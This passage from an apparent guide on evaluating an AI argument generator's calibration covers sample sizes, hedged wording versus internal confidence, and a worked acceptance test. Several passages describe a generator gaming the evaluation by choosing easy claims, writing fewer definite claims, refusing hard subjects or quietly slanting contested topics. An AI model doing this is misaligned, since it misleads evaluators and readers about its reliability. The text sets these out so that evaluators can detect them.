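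C is more useful than A, although an evaluator who looked only at ECE would prefer A. Subtracting ten points from C's numbers would turn it into B, while A can't be fixed so easily.

The difference also appears in real results. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their trivia-trained model on common-sense questions, its ECE was about the same as before training. But its AUROC had risen from 0.54 to 0.64, meaning its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

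Calibration can also improve with little change in discrimination. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type linked to cancer, before and after seeing an AI's predictions. In the one group whose calibration improved, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Discrimination rose by only 0.010, not clearly more than in the other groups. People in this group probably learned mainly to be less sure in general.

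Training may only adjust a generator's stated probabilities in a way that a fixed correction could match with less work. To check, the evaluator can fit a correction to the old version's probabilities on one set of claims, then compare the corrected old version with the new version on another set. If the corrected old version scores as well as the new one, training has not made the generator any better at telling which claims are likely.

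Someone other than the generator has to write the list of claims, because a generator that picks its own claims can inflate its discrimination score by choosing easy ones. If it wrote 50 truisms with 100% confidence and 50 absurdities with 0% confidence, its discrimination would be 0.25, the highest possible value.

### How many claims are enough

Suppose that claims stated at 80% come true only 70% of the time. With n independent claims, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The gap of ten points equals two standard errors when

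n = 4 × 0.21 / 0.1² = 84

With 84 claims, an evaluator who requires a gap of two standard errors would still miss the fault about half the time, since the observed share is about as likely to fall above 70% as below it. Catching the fault five times in six takes about 190 claims. These figures are for one confidence level, so a diagram with five groups needs about five times as many. Detecting a gap of five points instead of ten multiplies the number needed by about four.

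Claims from the same argument carry less information than independent claims because they tend to be right or wrong together. A warm summer could bring more visitors to Mill Street, fill the empty shops and crowd the car park, so three claims might test only one judgement. If each argument supplies m claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, n claims carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table shows how many claims are needed to match 84 independent ones when each argument supplies four claims at the 80% level.

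| Correlation within an argument | Claims needed | Arguments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 40 |
| 1 | 336 | 84 |

Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for machine-written arguments, so the evaluator has to estimate it from the test claims. Different arguments about the same event are also correlated. For example, fifty arguments about Mill Street all depend on the same pedestrian counter, so the test prompts should cover many towns and many kinds of decision. The evaluator can get a margin of error that accounts for correlation by repeatedly drawing whole events at random from the test set, with replacement, and measuring how much the results vary.

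### Whether the arguments still make definite claims

A generator can pass all these tests by writing less. The evaluator should therefore count the settled claims per argument, measure the share of the text left unscored, and compare both figures with those from the version before training.

Claims whose confidence a program can't read belong in the unscored share. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats unreadable confidence as a failure in its own right. It computed average confidence only for prompt versions that gave a readable figure at least 80% of the time. Even for those versions, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy.

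Evaluations can also leave out refusals. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked models to hedge when they were unsure. The share of questions the models declined to answer rose from 1% to 10%, and the researchers scored only the rest. That is reasonable for studying hedges, but an evaluator who excluded refusals would overlook a generator that avoids hard subjects.

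The evaluator needs two averages to tell whether the claims give the reader new information, because counting the claims doesn't show this. The first is the average squared distance between the generator's stated confidence and the baseline, (q − b)². The second is the average gain over the baseline, which is the baseline's squared error minus the generator's. If the distance has shrunk almost to zero, the generator has learned to repeat what the crowd already believes.

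Comparing the two figures shows how much of the generator's disagreement with the baseline was justified. Suppose the true probability lies a fraction k of the way from the baseline to the stated confidence. Then

Expected gain = k²(q − b)² − (1 − k)²(q − b)² = (2k − 1)(q − b)²

If the gain equals the distance, k is 1 and the generator differed from the baseline by the right amount. If the gain is zero, k is one half and the generator should have differed from the baseline by half as much.

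A generator could still score well on this test by making surprising claims about unimportant details, such as the colour of the new benches. Before the test, the evaluator can ask a few councillors which questions they want an argument about Mill Street to answer, and afterwards count how many of those questions the scored claims address.

### Whether the prose sounds as sure as the number

Even when an argument states a well-calibrated number, its confident prose can mislead readers who skip that number. Researchers studying this problem have mostly compared a model's words with its internal confidence rather than with a number in the text.

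Yona and colleagues set the pattern for this work. They estimated a model's internal confidence in an answer by asking it the same question 20 more times and measuring the share of new answers that did not contradict the original. A second model rated how decisive the original answer sounded, from 0 to 1. An answer's score is 1 minus the gap between the two figures. They averaged the scores within each level of internal confidence and then across levels, so that a model could not score well just by being sure of most of its answers. The result is called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

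*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 16 models and ten sets of questions. It also introduced prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedged language. The last two rows of the table are calculated for hypothetical models that use the same tone whatever their internal confidence.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Best result with special prompts |
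|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues, five models | 0.52–0.57 | 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues, 16 models | 0.36–0.54 | 0.75 |
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 | |
| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.75 | |

The last row shows a serious problem with this measure. A model that attached the same moderate hedge to every answer would match the best result in the table, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't show that the model's wording has begun to track its confidence. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative, and with simple prompts it was clearly positive for only two of the 16 models. Still, 83% of the time, people preferred answers from the new prompts to answers from a simple request to express uncertainty.

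Making a model's confidence match its correctness does not automatically fix its wording. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini recall facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, its cMFG on questions about obscure facts fell from 0.57 to 0.21. An evaluator therefore still needs to test the wording when the reliability diagram looks good.

Newer models still have the problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best current models at 0.5 to 0.7. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 30 models, reported confidence was only weakly related to internal confidence on the same question.

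In one experiment, training a model to reason at length made it sound more cautious without lowering its estimated confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model with a version trained on long reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The result depends heavily on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Across the models in the study, the correlation between internal confidence and decisiveness was 0.63 when confidence was estimated from the probabilities of the generated words and 0.10 when it was estimated by repeated sampling.

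A fixed dictionary of hedges would not solve this either. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured the average internal confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think", for 13 models. For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on other kinds. Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan included only hedged sentences.

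An argument generator is easier to test because its text states probabilities for its claims. The evaluator deletes these numbers, asks readers how likely each claim sounds, and compares their answers with the deleted numbers. The correlation matters as well as the average gap, because prose in one uniform tone could match the numbers on average. A model can replace most of the readers if the evaluator first compares its ratings with people's. Ratings from the model that Gani and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings on short texts. Readers should also rate the recommendation, which has no number, to check that it doesn't sound more certain than the claims supporting it.

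### New topics, contested topics and real readers

The evaluator should keep whole subjects out of training and report the results for each one separately. The model that Damani and colleagues trained was much less well calibrated on new kinds of questions, so a test on familiar subjects is weak evidence of calibration on others. Pooling subjects can also hide errors, since a generator whose stated confidence is ten points too high on transport and ten points too low on housing can look perfectly calibrated overall.

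On contested topics, the evaluator should also split the claims by which side they help. Suppose a generator leans towards closing streets. It gives 78% to claims that favour closures and 62% to an equal number that count against them, and 70% of each kind come true. Its average confidence is exactly right, yet every argument is slanted. To detect this, the evaluator should have people label the claims before anyone knows the outcomes, then compare the overstatement on the two sides. Published calibration tests have mostly used trivia, science and mathematics, so they offer little guidance on how large this slant is likely to be.

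In the final acceptance test, people should forecast the outcomes before and after reading, using everything they know. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they knew, but a shopkeeper on Mill Street won't do that and may know more than the generator. Readers' squared error should fall after reading, both on average and among those who started out on either side. If it rises among the best-informed readers, the text is leading them to abandon sound judgements.

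Good calibration in the generator doesn't guarantee this result. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the AI was right about 94% of the time, and different groups saw its predictions in different forms. People who saw well-calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, were no better calibrated afterwards. The group that improved had seen more cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy. This is a reason to test readers directly. It doesn't justify making an argument's numbers deliberately cautious, because the experiment measured what people had learned once they no longer had the AI.

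### A worked decision

Suppose a developer submits a generator trained on arguments about local policy. The evaluator runs the old and new versions on 500 prompts, each about a different event. Of these, 200 are on familiar subjects, 200 on new ones and 100 on contested ones. The results below are for familiar subjects unless a row is labeled otherwise.

| Test | Before training | After training | Limit set in advance | Result |
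|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled claims per argument | 5.0 | 4.6 | At least 4.5 | Pass |
| Share of words left unscored | 34% | 37% | At most 40% | Pass |
| Calibration error | 0.030 | 0.004 | At most 0.010 | Pass |
| Discrimination on a shared list of claims | 0.030 | 0.034 | No lower than before | Pass |
| Squared distance from the baseline | 0.050 | 0.030 | At least 0.020 | Pass |
| Gain over the baseline | −0.010 | 0.024 | Two standard errors above zero | Pass |
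| How sure the prose sounds, minus the number | +2 points | +14 points | Within 5 points | Fail |
| Overstatement on new subjects | +19 points | +8 points | Within 5 points | Fail |
| Difference in overstatement between sides, contested subjects | 5 points (±12) | 4 points (±12) | Within 5 points | Undecided |
| Fall in readers' squared error | 0.002 | 0.019 | Two standard errors above zero | Pass |

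The evaluator should reject this version for general use, although its numbers on familiar subjects are good. It disagrees with the baseline less than before, but k has risen from 0.4 to 0.9, so most of the remaining disagreement is justified. Training lowered the numbers but left the prose as assertive as before, so anyone who skips the numbers will be misled. The developer can have the generator rewrite its prose without changing the numbers, and the evaluator can then repeat the wording and reader tests on new prompts. Reusing the old prompts would favour a version that happened to suit them.

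If the rewritten version passes, the evaluator can approve it for the familiar subjects only. Subtracting eight points on new subjects would be unsafe, because the next new subject may need a different correction. For contested subjects, the margin of error is too wide to support any verdict, and narrowing it from 12 points to 5 would take almost six times as many events. Until those events have resolved, the council could use the generator to forecast visits to Mill Street if street closures were among its training subjects, but not for an argument about a question that divides the town politically.
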